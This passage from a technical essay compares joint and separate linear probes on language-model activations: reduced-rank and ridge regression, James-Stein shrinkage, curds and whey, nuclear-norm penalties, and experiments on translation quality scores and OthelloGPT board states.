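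The resulting B has rank r, but its r underlying probes have memorised their combined scores. *Reduced rank linear regression* (2026), a blog post that derives the method by hand, warns that the rank limit does not regularise in this case and that the fit looks much better than it is.

Reduced-rank regression can also keep a combination of targets that no probe could predict. Suppose each translation gets an accuracy score of s + g and a fluency score of −s + g, where s is how far the translator put accuracy before fluency and g is the rater's generosity. Let s have variance 1 and g variance 2, and suppose the activation encodes s perfectly and g not at all. The difference between the scores is then predictable, but their sum, which is not, has the larger variance. With ample data, a rank-1 fit keeps the difference and reaches an R² of 1/3 on both targets. When d ≥ n, it keeps the sum, and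 the held-out R² is zero at best.

This failure sets in gradually as d approaches n. On average, the covariance of the fitted values is

BᵀΣB + (d/n)C

where B is the true coefficient matrix, Σ is the covariance of the activations in the sample and C is the residual covariance. With d = 50 and n = 500, only a tenth of the residual covariance leaks into the choice of patterns. With 2,560 dimensions and the 2,783 training translations, 92% does. In the generosity example, the rank-1 fit switches to the wrong pattern once d exceeds half of n.

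### Adding a ridge penalty

Mukherjee and Zhu (2011), in *Reduced Rank Ridge Regression and Its Kernel Extensions*, keep the rank limit and add the ridge penalty, minimising

‖Y − XB‖² + λ‖B‖² subject to rank(B) ≤ r

They solve it by adding artificial data. Put d extra rows under X, forming the matrix √λ·I, and d rows of zeros under Y. The squared error on the extra rows is λ‖B‖², so the penalised problem becomes ordinary reduced-rank regression on n + d rows. There are now more rows than coefficients, and the fit can no longer reproduce every label. The solution is

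B = B(λ)VVᵀ, with B(λ) = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

and the columns of V are the r leading eigenvectors of YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

This matrix measures how well the activations account for each combination of targets, giving less weight to fits that depend on unreliable directions. The part of a combined score along an activation direction with singular value σ gets weight σ²/(σ² + λ), so a label pattern that can only be matched through directions in which the activations hardly vary gets little weight. In the generosity example, the penalty therefore helps if the network represents s along a high-variance direction. As λ goes to zero with d ≥ n, every weight goes to 1 and the method again finds the principal components of the labels, so a very small penalty doesn't help.

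The decomposition has to include the artificial rows. Decomposing only XB(λ), the ridge predictions for the real texts, gives different patterns in general. Wu and Pillow print the version without these rows in their main text, but the derivation in their appendix leads to the formula above.

The other remedy, which *Reduced rank linear regression* suggests, is to project the activations X onto their leading m principal components, with m well below n, and run reduced-rank regression on those m components. The leakage is then (m/n)C. This projection discards low-variance directions, whereas ridge only downweights them, so the probe misses a target that the network encodes in a low-variance direction.

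Mukherjee and Zhu tested reduced-rank ridge in simulations with d = 50, q = 20 and n = 100. The true B had rank 10 or 20 with equal non-zero singular values, or rank 1 with a single large one, and the correlation between neighbouring inputs ranged from 0 to 0.9. They tuned every method on a separate validation set of 100 examples. Reduced-rank ridge had the lowest error in every setting. This is expected, because it includes both ridge regression with a shared λ and plain reduced-rank regression as special cases, and the validation set was large enough to choose between them. Its lead was largest when B had rank 10. Plain reduced-rank regression did clearly worse than separate ridge fits when B had full rank, and nearly as well as reduced-rank ridge when B had rank 1. Separate ridge fits came closer to the best method as the inputs became more correlated, which matters here because activation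 dimensions are usually correlated.

Wu and Pillow found a similar benefit in recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where they predicted 37 neurons from 111. The ridge version had a higher held-out R² at every rank from 1 to 10. They picked λ using the same test error they report, which makes the ridge version look slightly better than it is.

### Scaling the targets and weighting the noise

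Reduced-rank regression ranks patterns by predicted variance, so changing the units of one target can change the predictions for all of them. With the unscaled program scores from earlier, the leading pattern would be almost entirely memory use. Dividing each target by its standard deviation gives them all equal weight.

If the aim is to estimate the shared directions precisely, targets with less noise should get more weight, so it makes sense to divide each target by the standard deviation of its residuals instead of scaling all targets to equal variance. For example, if two standardised targets have R² of 0.8 and 0.1, their predicted variances are also 0.8 and 0.1. Dividing these by the residual variances gives 4 and 0.11. The cleaner target then dominates the fit even more, and a low-rank model is more likely to predict the noisier one poorly.

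Weighting by the full residual covariance C also accounts for correlated errors. C affects the solution only when the rank is limited, because otherwise it cancels out, as Zellner's result showed. The method is to multiply Y by C^(−1/2), run reduced-rank regression, and multiply the resulting coefficients by C^(1/2). Patterns along which the targets share large errors then count for less, so the fit would no longer favor the pattern produced by the raters' generosity.

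C is unknown, so Wu and Pillow alternate between estimating B and estimating C from the residuals, which took one to ten rounds in their experiments. In simulations with 50 inputs, 50 targets and 1,000 samples, the weighting helped more as they increased the noise in one target. On the monkey recordings, the weighting improved predictions at ranks above 3, but by less than the ridge penalty did. They suspect this is because of errors in the estimate of C.

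### Choosing the rank

Most people choose r by cross-validation. They fit on part of the data, measure the error on the rest for each candidate rank, rotate the parts and keep the rank with the lowest average error. Trying every rank takes little extra compute, because one singular value decomposition gives the solution for all of them. With a ridge penalty, the rank and λ need a joint search, since each affects the best value of the other. On the monkey recordings, held-out R² peaked at rank 4 without the penalty and at rank 7 with it. Mukherjee and Zhu also found that the penalty raised the selected rank, using data from a simulated polymer reactor with 56 observations and 6 targets. Plain reduced-rank regression mostly selected rank 1 or 2, favouring one group of highly correlated targets over the rest, and the ridge version mostly selected 3. A low selected rank may therefore reflect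 noisy estimation, and is weak evidence that the network uses only that many directions.

The held-out error curve is often flat near its minimum, so the selected rank can vary between data splits. Wu and Pillow describe a steadier rule, used by Semedo and co-workers: choose the smallest rank whose performance is within one standard error of the best.

Bunea and colleagues avoid repeated fitting by charging for rank directly. They minimise

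‖Y − XB‖² + μ·rank(B)

Each extra direction lowers the squared error by the square of the corresponding singular value of Ŷ and adds μ to the penalty, so the solution keeps exactly those directions whose singular value is at least √μ. The choice of μ depends on how large a singular value noise alone can produce. For independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the largest singular value due to noise is on average at most σ(√q + √rank(X)), and √μ should be just above this bound.

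With d = 50, q = 20 and σ = 1, the threshold is about 11.5. Squaring it and dividing by 500 texts gives a variance of 0.27 in the fitted values, close to the error that a spurious third direction adds. The theorem that the rule finds the true rank with high probability requires every true singular value to exceed twice the threshold, which corresponds to a variance of about 1.1. Real but weaker directions may go undetected. Bunea and colleagues regard this as a reason to aim for what they call the effective rank, which counts only the singular values large enough to matter. If a matrix has rank 100 but only three such values, the useful answer is three.

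The rule needs σ, which is hard to estimate when the fit leaves no residuals. *Adaptive estimation of the rank of the coefficient matrix* (2017) develops a self-tuning criterion. The rule also assumes that errors are independent across targets, which is a more serious problem for human ratings. If the residuals of 20 targets all have correlation 0.3, their shared component has variance 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. When d = 50 and n = 500, a tenth of that, 0.67, ends up in the fitted values. This is well above 0.27, so the rule would keep a direction made up only of shared rating errors. Cross-validation is safer because a direction fitted to errors in the training texts does not help on new texts.

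### Yes-or-no labels

The factored form UVᵀ also works for yes-or-no labels. Each target's score is a sum of the r numbers Uᵀx, weighted by that target's row of V, plus an intercept. The logistic function turns the score into a probability. Training chooses U and V to minimise the sum of the logistic losses. In neural-network code, this is a linear layer from d to r followed by a linear layer from r to q, with no non-linearity in between. Other kinds of target work similarly. For example, *A Poisson reduced-rank regression model for association mapping in sequencing data* factorises the coefficient matrix this way to model gene counts.

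Reduced-rank regression has no closed-form solution with the logistic loss, because this loss does not split into residuals and fitted values. Instead, one can alternate between fitting V and fitting U. With U fixed, each target needs a small separate logistic regression on r numbers, and with V fixed, finding U is also a convex problem. Each step lowers the loss, but the joint problem is not convex, so the result may depend on the starting point. Reduced-rank ridge regression on the labels coded as 0 and 1 gives a reasonable starting point.

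Having more coefficients than texts causes the same problem as before. If d ≥ n, XU can equal any n by r matrix, so an unpenalised fit finds a low-rank approximation of the label matrix and memorises it. Penalising the size of U and V makes the fit depend on the activations again.

### Related methods

Several other methods also predict the targets from r combinations of the activation numbers, and they differ in how they choose the combinations.

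Principal component regression projects the activations onto the r directions in which they vary most, then fits each target to the projected activations by least squares. The labels don't affect the choice of directions, so for a given r, fitting the targets jointly or separately gives the same probes, even though they share a projection.

Canonical correlation analysis finds the combination of activations and the combination of targets that are most correlated with each other, even if that combination of targets accounts for little variance. Wu and Pillow note that it is equivalent to reduced-rank regression when the targets are whitened, meaning transformed to be uncorrelated with equal variance. It is useless for probes when d ≥ n and there is no penalty, because some combination of activations then has a training correlation of 1 with any combination of targets.

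Partial least squares maximises covariance instead of correlation, which favours directions that both predict the targets and have high variance in the activation. Its first pair of directions is the leading pair of singular vectors of XᵀY. The method then removes that component from X, repeats the search until it has r components, and regresses the targets on them. It never inverts XᵀX, so it can run when d exceeds n, and with few components it does not reproduce the labels. As λ becomes very large in reduced-rank ridge, the patterns in V approach the singular vectors of XᵀY, and at rank 1 both methods then use the same direction in the activation. In Mukherjee and Zhu's simulations, partial least squares and principal component regression performed about as well as plain reduced-rank regression and worse than the methods with a ridge penalty.

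In *Large multi-response linear regression estimation based on low-rank pre-smoothing*, Tian, Gibberd and colleagues (2026) describe a variant that needs less computation. They take V from the singular value decomposition of Y instead of Ŷ, which amounts to replacing the labels with a low-rank approximation before fitting ordinary least squares. In simulations with d = q = 10 and between 20 and 50 examples, reduced-rank regression was slightly better than pre-smoothing when the true rank of B was 5. When B had full rank, pre-smoothing was better in the smallest samples and worse in larger ones. If the errors have equal variance in all directions, pre-smoothing reduces the variance of the coefficients to about r/q of the least-squares value. It helps little when the errors are concentrated in a few directions, because it tends to keep those directions.

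Pre-smoothing is less useful for probes. It reduces computation more as the number of targets grows, but most of the computation for a probe with thousands of dimensions goes into factorising XᵀX, which both methods require. When d ≥ n, Ŷ equals Y, so pre-smoothing is the same estimator as unpenalised reduced-rank regression and fails in the same way.

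## Shrinking many probes towards one another

A rank limit forces all the probes to use the same r directions in the activation. Shrinkage across targets is milder, pulling the coefficients of different probes towards one another, or towards common directions, by an amount that usually depends on the data. The theory behind it starts from a result about plain measurements, not activations.

### The James-Stein estimator

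Suppose there are k unknown numbers θ₁, …, θₖ and one measurement of each, Xᵢ, with independent normal errors of variance 1. They could be the coefficients of k probes on one activation dimension, each divided by its standard error. Taking every measurement at face value gives a total expected squared error of k. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proposed shrinking all of them by a common factor:

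θ̂ᵢ = (1 − (k − 2)/S) Xᵢ, with S = ΣXᵢ²

They proved that for three or more numbers, the total expected squared error of this estimate is below k whatever the true values are, even if the numbers are unrelated.

It works because noise spreads the measurements out. On average S equals Σθᵢ² + k, so the measurements taken together are larger than the true values, and S itself indicates by how much. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give a bound on the total error:

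k − (k − 2)²/(k − 2 + Σθᵢ²)

If every true value is zero, the total error is only 2, however many numbers there are, but shrinking barely reduces the error when the true values are large.

The guarantee covers only the total error, so a single estimate can get much worse. For example, if nine of ten measurements have a true value of 0 and one has a true value of 4, S averages 26 and a typical shrink factor is 1 − 8/26 = 0.69. With a fixed factor c, the expected squared error for a true value θ is c² + (1 − c)²θ².

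| Method | Error for each of the nine zeros | Error for the tenth value | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Factor fixed at 0.69 | 0.48 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Factor computed from the data | 0.47 | 2.9 | 7.2 |

The last row shows what the James-Stein formula gives in practice. It does worse on the tenth value than the fixed factor does, because S includes the tenth measurement. When that measurement is too low, S is small, so the formula shrinks it the most.

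According to Efron and Morris, shrinkage can raise the expected error of a single estimate to about k/4 times its unshrunk value, where k is the number of targets. For forty targets, that is roughly a tenfold increase. A researcher who wants the best average over many targets may accept that risk, but one who cares about a single unusual target should not.

### Which estimates to combine

In the example, if we knew that the tenth value was different, we could shrink only the other nine, and the total error would be 2 + 1 = 3 instead of 7.2. In 1973 Efron and Morris studied this problem for two sets of parameters that may or may not be related. One can apply the estimator to each set separately or to both together, and they constructed compromises that are usually preferable to either option.

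One can also shrink towards the average of the measurements instead of zero. This uses one more degree of freedom, so k − 2 becomes k − 3. Efron and Morris tried this on 18 baseball players, predicting each player's batting average for the rest of the 1970 season from his first 45 at bats. After a transformation that equalises the variances, the formula kept 21% of each player's distance from the group average. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players.

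One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom the researchers included because he was known to be exceptionally good. He began the season at .400 and hit .346 afterwards, but the formula predicted .290. In 1972, Efron and Morris had proposed a remedy that limits how far any estimate may move from its own measurement. For the batting data, a limit of 0.68 standard deviations cuts the largest possible expected error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52 and keeps 80% of the expected reduction in error from shrinking. With the limit, the prediction for Clemente was .351.

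Limiting the shrinkage makes an estimate worse when an extreme measurement really is due to luck. Thurman Munson started at .178 and then hit .316. Full shrinkage predicted .244 for him and the limited version predicted only .218, which increased the largest error in the group. Over all 18 players, the limited version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.0, compared with 3.5 for full shrinkage and 3.9 for a slightly looser limit.

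The same technique would work for probes. After a joint fit, one can keep each coefficient, or each target's prediction, within a set number of standard errors of its value in the separate fit. This bounds the harm to an unusual target without anyone having to identify it first.

### Curds and whey

The James-Stein estimator applies one factor to everything. Breiman and Friedman (1997), in *Predicting Multivariate Responses in Multiple Linear Regression*, proposed a method for several targets that uses a different factor for each of q combinations of the targets. They called it curds and whey. It has four steps:

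1. Fit every target separately by least squares, giving coefficients B₀ and predictions Ŷ = XB₀.
2. Find the canonical combinations of the targets. The first is the weighted sum of targets that correlates most strongly with some weighted sum of the activation numbers. Each later one does the same among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Put the weights in the columns of a q by q matrix A, and convert the predictions to these coordinates, ŶA.
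3. Multiply each converted prediction by its own factor f, which is close to 1 for a combination that the activation predicts well and close to 0 for one that it hardly predicts.
4. Convert back to the original targets. The coefficients are now B = B₀AFA⁻¹, where F has the factors on its diagonal.

The best factor follows from the same trade-off between bias and variance as the best ridge penalty for a single target. Let c² be the squared canonical correlation, which is the R² that the best linear probe would reach on that combination with unlimited data. Putting c² in place of R² in the earlier ridge calculation gives

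f = c²/(c² + (d/n)(1 − c²))

Here the activation dimensions can be correlated or differ in variance, because the factor multiplies whole least-squares predictions.

Nobody knows the true c², and the value in the training texts is too high, because least squares also fits some of the noise. A combination that the activation cannot predict at all still gets a squared correlation of about d/n. The formula that Breiman and Friedman use for sample correlations allows for this. With ρ̂² for the sample value and t for d/n, Bierman, in *Interpretable Multi-label Classification by Means of Multivariate Linear Regression*, gives it as

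f = (1 − t)(ρ̂² − t) / ((1 − t)²ρ̂² + t²(1 − ρ̂²))

At d/n = 0.1, the two formulas agree closely once the first uses the true value and the second the inflated one.

| True c² | Best factor | Typical sample value | Factor computed from the sample value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.145 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

A sample value of 0.05 would give a factor of −0.9. Noise alone produces a larger value on average, so it is sensible to set the factor to zero in this case.

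Suppose the canonical combinations of accuracy and fluency are their sum, with c² = 0.9, and their difference, with c² = 0.05. Multiplying the predicted sum by 0.99 and the predicted difference by 0.34 makes the new accuracy prediction 0.67 times the old one plus 0.32 times the fluency prediction. If the labels have a correlation of 0.5, the ideal R² for each target is 0.69. Separate least-squares probes reach 0.656, ridge probes with their own best penalties reach 0.658 (for uncorrelated activation dimensions of equal variance), and curds and whey reaches 0.672. Ridge gains little because both targets are well encoded and need little shrinkage, while their difference needs much more, and a penalty on one target at a time cannot shrink the difference separately.

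The method mixes the predictions because one of the two combinations is more predictable than the other, which can happen even when the labels are uncorrelated. In the toy case, where the probes share one direction and have opposite errors, the ideal factors are 1 for the sum and 0 for the difference, so both probes become their average. If all combinations are equally predictable, the factors are equal and the method does not mix the predictions.

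### Evidence on curds and whey

Breiman and Friedman report extensive simulations in which their method was more accurate than several earlier ones, including partial least squares. They found substantial gains when the targets were correlated and no loss of accuracy when they were uncorrelated. The journal printed the paper with comments from 24 researchers (Garthwaite, Brown and colleagues, 1997, *Predicting multivariate responses in multiple linear regression*). Two of them, Stone and Brooks, had developed their own joint method in 1994 and concluded that joint fitting is seldom worthwhile.

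Bierman's later tests on seven public data sets with yes-or-no labels suggest when curds and whey helps. She fitted linear regressions to the labels and set each label's threshold so that the label was predicted as often on the test data as it occurred in training. Averaged over the data sets, curds and whey got 10.7% of individual labels wrong, separate least squares 11.1%, and reduced-rank regression 11.7%, although Bierman did not tune the rank. The gain over separate least squares was largest on a music data set with 593 examples and 72 inputs, where the error fell from 24.6% to 21.6%. On a video data set with 43,907 examples and 120 inputs, the two methods' errors were 4.01% and 4.00%. This pattern is expected if the benefit comes entirely from reducing estimation error, which is negligible once there are hundreds of times as many examples as inputs.

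At the other extreme, a text data set had 1,001 inputs and 1,702 examples, including the test examples. Separate least squares and curds and whey both got about 9% of its labels wrong, twice the error of the separate classifiers that Bierman used as a baseline. Those classifiers also had a lower average error over all seven data sets, 9.0%. Choosing a better separate method improved the predictions more than sharing across the linear regressions did.

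Most probes are closer to the text data set than to the video one. When d ≥ n, every canonical correlation in the training texts is 1 and the formula for f breaks down. One remedy is again to reduce the activations to m principal components first and use m/n in place of d/n. The other is to replace the formula with a second regression. *Joint estimation of sparse multivariate regression and conditional graphical models* (2013) describes the separate fits as the curds and a refit of each target on all the fitted values as the whey. For probes, the first stage would be ridge regression. The refit would have to use predictions for texts left out of the first stage's training, because predictions for the training texts are close to copies of the labels. This is a linear form of the stacking described earlier. The refit estimates q² numbers, which is 9 for three translation scores and 1,600 for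 forty targets, so with many targets it needs a penalty too.

### A ridge penalty with a matrix in it

Ridge regression on separate probes charges for the size of each column of B. Brown and Zidek (1980), in *Adaptive Multivariate Ridge Regression*, generalise the single number λ to a ridge matrix, K, with one row and one column per target. The condition for the solution becomes

XᵀXB + BK = XᵀY

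If K is diagonal, this is a separate ridge regression for each target, with its own λ. Off-diagonal entries make the coefficients for one target depend on the labels of another.

Brown and Zidek use Bayesian reasoning to choose among the possible generalisations. Suppose the q coefficients on each activation dimension have a normal prior with mean zero and covariance matrix T, independently across dimensions. The off-diagonal entries of T express how similar the probes are. The best K is then T⁻¹C, where C is the residual covariance as before. K therefore depends on both the similarity of the coefficients and the correlation of the residuals, which have opposing effects.

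The earlier ridge example shows this. Each activation is a single number, with XᵀX = 100 and λ = 100, and the least-squares coefficients are 1 for accuracy and 0 for fluency.

| Assumed correlation between true coefficients | Residual correlation | Accuracy coefficient | Fluency coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 |

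In the third row, the two probes are probably similar and their errors are independent, so the coefficients move towards each other. In the last row, the probes are just as similar, but their errors are also correlated, and the two correlations cancel, giving the same result as fitting separately. Human ratings may often be close to this case, since one rater's scores for related qualities share that rater's errors. A method that models only one of the two correlations would then move the coefficients in the wrong direction or too far.

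Specifying K in full takes many numbers, since T alone has q(q + 1)/2 free entries, which is 6 for three targets and 820 for forty. A common simplification gives all targets the same prior variance and every pair the same correlation κ, so only λ and κ need tuning. If the residuals are independent with equal variance, the average of the q probes then gets a penalty of λ/(1 + (q − 1)κ), and each probe's deviation from the average gets λ/(1 − κ). The probes are fitted separately at κ = 0 and become identical as κ approaches 1.

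The adaptive rules that Brown and Zidek discuss estimate the shrinkage from the data instead. One is a version of the James-Stein estimator for several targets at once, due to Efron and Morris. When the residuals are independent across targets with variance σ², it takes the singular value decomposition of the fitted values, as reduced-rank regression does, and multiplies the pattern with singular value s by

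1 − (d − q − 1)σ²/s²

With one target, this reduces to the James-Stein formula. Strong patterns keep nearly all their size, while weak ones shrink a lot. Beran (2007), in *Estimating a mean matrix*, constructs related adaptive fits with lower error than least squares in large problems. These results also concern total error, so the fit for any single target can still be less accurate than least squares.

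### The nuclear norm as a soft limit on rank

The nuclear norm of B is the sum of its singular values. One can use it as a penalty:

minimise ‖Y − XB‖² + μ‖B‖*, with ‖B‖* = Σ sₖ(B)

*On The Degrees of Freedom of Reduced-rank Estimators in Multivariate Regression* explains that this penalty reduces the rank and shrinks the coefficients at the same time. For example, when the activation dimensions are uncorrelated with variance 1, so that XᵀX = nI, the solution subtracts μ/(2n) from every singular value of the least-squares coefficients and sets any that would be negative to zero. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.2 and μ/(2n) is 0.5, they become 2.5, 0.5 and 0. A hard limit of rank 2 would also remove the 0.2 but leave 3 and 1 unchanged.

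Subtracting a constant is a crude way to remove noise, because a penalty strong enough to eliminate the spurious directions also takes the same amount off the real ones. The curds-and-whey factors and the James-Stein formula for several targets, by contrast, leave strong patterns almost intact. The nuclear-norm problem is convex, however, so an optimiser cannot end up in a poor local minimum, even with the logistic loss for yes-or-no labels. The penalty also works when d ≥ n, for the same reason ridge does.

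Some researchers may use this penalty without knowing it. The smallest value of (‖U‖² + ‖V‖²)/2 over all factorizations B = UVᵀ is the nuclear norm of B. A probe with two linear layers and ordinary weight decay on both is therefore a nuclear-norm probe, provided its hidden layer is at least as wide as the rank of the solution. The weight decay links the targets, even though the probe looks like q separate linear probes with a redundant layer in front.

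### Penalties that learn how the targets are related

Other methods estimate the covariance between targets along with the coefficients. *A Cluster Elastic Net for Multivariate Regression* (2017) summarises several. One of them, multivariate regression with covariance estimation (MRCE, 2010), estimates B and the inverse of the residual covariance matrix C by penalised maximum likelihood. A method from 2012 also estimates the covariance of the coefficients across targets, which is the matrix T above. Unlike MRCE, it can therefore distinguish the second and fourth rows of the table on ridge matrices, which differ only in the correlation between the true coefficients.

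MRCE can alternate between two steps. Given C, it fits B with the errors weighted by C⁻¹, and given B, it re-estimates C⁻¹ from the residuals. Both B and C⁻¹ get a lasso penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each entry and sets small entries to exactly zero. Without the penalty on B, the error weights would cancel, as in Zellner's result, so one target's labels affect another target's probe only through the combination of error weights and penalty. If the residuals are uncorrelated, the off-diagonal entries of C⁻¹ go to zero and each probe is fitted separately.

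Two things make these methods harder to use for probes than for the problems they were designed for. The lasso on B suits problems in which only a few inputs matter, but the information about a target may be spread over many activation dimensions. Also, when d is close to or larger than n, C has to be estimated from held-out texts unless the penalty on B is strong.

*A Cluster Elastic Net* sorts the targets into clusters while fitting their probes, and shrinks the fitted values within each cluster towards one another. A target unlike the others can end up in a cluster of its own, where they no longer affect it. The researcher has to choose the number of clusters and the strength of the shrinkage.

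### Hard limits and soft shrinkage

The methods differ most in what they do to targets that turn out to be unrelated.

| Method | What the targets share | What needs tuning | Result for unrelated targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| James-Stein | One shrink factor | Nothing, if the noise variance is known | Total error still falls, but one target can lose a lot |
| Curds and whey | Combinations of targets, each with a factor | Nothing with the formula, otherwise the second-stage penalty | Each probe shrinks by its own factor, apart from errors in the combinations |
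| Multivariate ridge | The ridge matrix K | From two numbers to all the entries of K | K is diagonal and the ridge probes are separate |
| Nuclear norm | Directions in the activation | μ | With uncorrelated activations, all probes lose about the same length, so weak ones can vanish |
| Learned covariance | C, T or both | At least two penalty strengths | Off-diagonal entries go to zero and the probes separate |
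| Rank limit | Exactly r directions | r | The fit loses all signal outside the r directions |

In the toy case where good translators do both things well, the true accuracy probe is (1, 0). A rank-1 fit gives (0.5, 0.5) on average, however many texts there are. Curds and whey with the best factors gives about (0.81, 0.14) with 20 texts and (0.97, 0.02) with 200. Tian and colleagues show the same difference in their formula for the error of a low-rank projection, where the sample size n divides the variance but not the bias. Cross-validation reduces this bias by choosing a higher rank as n grows, but it still includes each direction at full strength or leaves it out. Changing a few training texts can therefore add or remove a direction near the cut-off, which can change every probe noticeably.

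Soft methods are flexible, but they have to estimate how related the targets are, which adds error. Suppose every true coefficient is zero, with d = 50 and q = 20, and scale the squared error so that each of the 1,000 least-squares coefficients contributes 1. A single James-Stein factor for all of them reduces the total from 1,000 to 2. The version for several targets, which in effect estimates a 20 by 20 covariance matrix, reduces it only to q(q + 1) = 420. With three targets instead of twenty, this version reduces the total from 150 to 12, so the extra flexibility adds little error.

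For a handful of targets, estimating the full matrix is reasonable as long as d is well below n, which may require reducing the activations to principal components first. With dozens of targets, it is better to tune one or two numbers, such as λ and κ, or to shrink within groups fixed in advance. If the probes lie in a space of two or three directions and the signal is strong, a hard limit on the number of directions removes more noise than any of these methods and adds no bias. Including κ = 0 in the tuning grid allows separate probes to be selected if they do best on the validation texts, although a κ chosen for the average error over all targets can still be wrong for one of them.

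## Joint and separate probes compared on transformer activations

Joint fitting should help most when there are many targets, few texts, and probes that lie close to a common low-dimensional space. None of the three transformer experiments below meets all these conditions, and joint fitting did not clearly raise accuracy in any of them. It can still be useful if it reduces the number of coefficients or shows how the directions for different targets are related.

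### A few quality scores per text

The most direct test of reduced-rank regression is part of DUALVIEW, the system behind the translation example. Su and colleagues used activations from eight frozen language models, the largest with 122 billion parameters, to predict 21 targets in five data sets.

| Texts | Training texts | Targets | Highest rank allowed | Coefficients saved at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
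| Introductions to research papers | 718 | Contribution, soundness, presentation, overall score | 3 of 4 | 25% |
| Summaries | 1,575 | Completeness, conciseness, faithfulness | 2 of 3 | 33% |
| Translations | 2,783 | Accuracy, fluency, style | 2 of 3 | 33% |
| Chatbot replies | 4,331 | Values, fluency, factuality, safety, diversity, creativity, helpfulness | 6 of 7 | 14% |
| Programs | 17,211 | Tests passed, running time, peak memory, memory use over time | 3 of 4 | 25% |

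They used the averaged activation described earlier, taken from the next-to-last layer with a prompt that describes all the targets. They fitted ridge probes to this "broad" activation with and without a rank limit, chose the rank and penalty using validation texts, and repeated everything on three random splits of the data.

With the rank limit, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.383 with the true scores, compared with 0.388 without it. The typical error, divided by the target's standard deviation, was 0.893 with the limit and 0.892 without. The rank limit therefore didn't improve the predictions, but the differences are too small to show that it made them worse. For two other comparisons, Su and colleagues resampled the test data and found 95% confidence intervals for the difference in correlation that were 0.012 and 0.017 wide. If the uncertainty is similar here, a gap of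 0.005 could easily be due to chance.

The fit without a rank limit differs slightly from a set of separate probes because it uses one ridge penalty for all the targets. Probes with their own penalties might have done slightly better. The rank-limited fit was also at a disadvantage, because its rank had to be lower than the number of targets and so a full-rank fit could never be chosen using the validation texts. The coefficient counts for the complete system imply that, for each of the eight models, the selected rank was 1 in at least one case and 6 in at least one other, the highest value allowed for the seven ratings of chatbot replies.

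With so few targets, a rank limit cannot change much unless it is very strict. A limit of one less than the number of targets drops only the combination of targets whose predictions vary least, and the ridge penalty has already shrunk those predictions. If a data set has three targets of variance 1 and the dropped predictions have a variance of 0.03, the effect on the average R² is small. If those predictions are pure noise, dropping them reduces the total squared error by 0.03 and raises the average R² by 0.01. If they are as accurate as their variance suggests, dropping them lowers the average R² by 0.01. A rank of 1 would remove much more noise, but it would force every probe to be a multiple of the same vector. In the earlier example with twenty targets, a rank of 2 removed 86% of the free parameters and still allowed the probes to differ in direction.

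The experiment also provides little evidence about small samples, where the risk formula predicts the largest gains. Su and colleagues report the rank comparison only as an average over all models and data sets, so a gain on the 718 research papers could have offset a loss elsewhere. They refit the complete system on smaller training sets, starting at 64 texts, but compared it only with existing methods, not with a full-rank version.

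### One coefficient vector for several questions

The full system also uses a second, "focused" kind of activation. After the text, the prompt continues with an instruction to assess one target only, such as fluency, and the activation at the last token serves as evidence for that target. A translation therefore has three focused activations, one for each score. This makes a stronger kind of sharing possible, in which all targets use the same coefficients:

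ŷⱼ = xⱼᵀb + aⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation after the question about target j, and only the intercept aⱼ differs between targets. The predictions can still differ because the activations do. For the translations, the joint fit estimates one vector from 8,349 pooled labelled examples, instead of three vectors from 2,783 examples each.

| Evidence | Probe for the broad activation | Probe for the focused activations | Correlation | Error |
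|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused only | None | One vector for all targets | 0.377 | 0.912 |
| Focused only | None | One vector per target | 0.379 | 0.893 |
| Both | Rank limit | One vector for all targets | 0.432 | 0.873 |
| Both | Rank limit | One vector per target | 0.432 | 0.873 |
| Both | No rank limit | One vector for all targets | 0.433 | 0.873 |
| Both | No rank limit | One vector per target | 0.429 | 0.874 |

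On the focused activations alone, sharing the vector raised the error from 0.893 to 0.912 but hardly affected the correlation. Correlation ignores the scale and average level of the predictions, so the shared vector ranked the texts about as well as separate vectors did. Most of the extra error probably came from predictions on the wrong scale. Predictions should vary widely for a well-encoded target and stay close to the mean for a poorly encoded one, which is hard to do with one shared vector. Adding a separate multiplier for each target might remove most of the extra error.

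When the system used both kinds of evidence, all four ways of sharing performed equally well. The version with the most sharing needed between 5,100 and 57,400 coefficients, depending on the model and data set, and the version with the least needed between 15,400 and 114,700. This reduction is small compared with the billions of parameters in the language model. Most of the computation also remains, because the language model has to process a separate instruction for each target regardless of how the probes share coefficients. Su and colleagues call sharing mainly an "efficiency mechanism", but they did not measure the total reduction in computation.

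Adding the focused activations to the broad one did improve accuracy, raising the correlation from 0.388 to 0.432 (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.033 to 0.050). To check where the gain came from, Su and colleagues gave each target the focused activation from a question about a different target. The correlation fell to 0.389, about the same as with the broad activation alone, so practically all of the improvement came from asking the model about the right target.

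Fitting the probes for the two kinds of evidence together also helped a little. When the researchers fitted them independently and combined their predictions with a tuned weight, the correlation was 0.419. The full system, which alternates between the probes and fits each to what the other leaves unexplained, reached 0.432. But this is joint fitting across sources of evidence, which would be possible even with a single target.

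More elaborate sharing between targets did not do better than plain ridge regression. Su and colleagues adapted seven existing methods to frozen language models. The best was GAT-AES, an essay-grading network that passes information between the targets. It had between 1.8 and 4.7 million coefficients and reached a correlation of 0.365, compared with 0.388 for ridge regression on the broad activation. The adaptation left out some of the network's original inputs, such as handcrafted essay features, so the result may understate how well the method can perform.

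### Sixty-four squares and three colours

A rank limit can help more when there are dozens of targets. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. An earlier team that included Viégas and Wattenberg trained it on the move lists of 20 million Othello games to predict which moves are legal next. OthelloGPT never receives the board position as input, but linear probes on its activations can predict whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds a piece of the player to move or holds a piece of the opponent.

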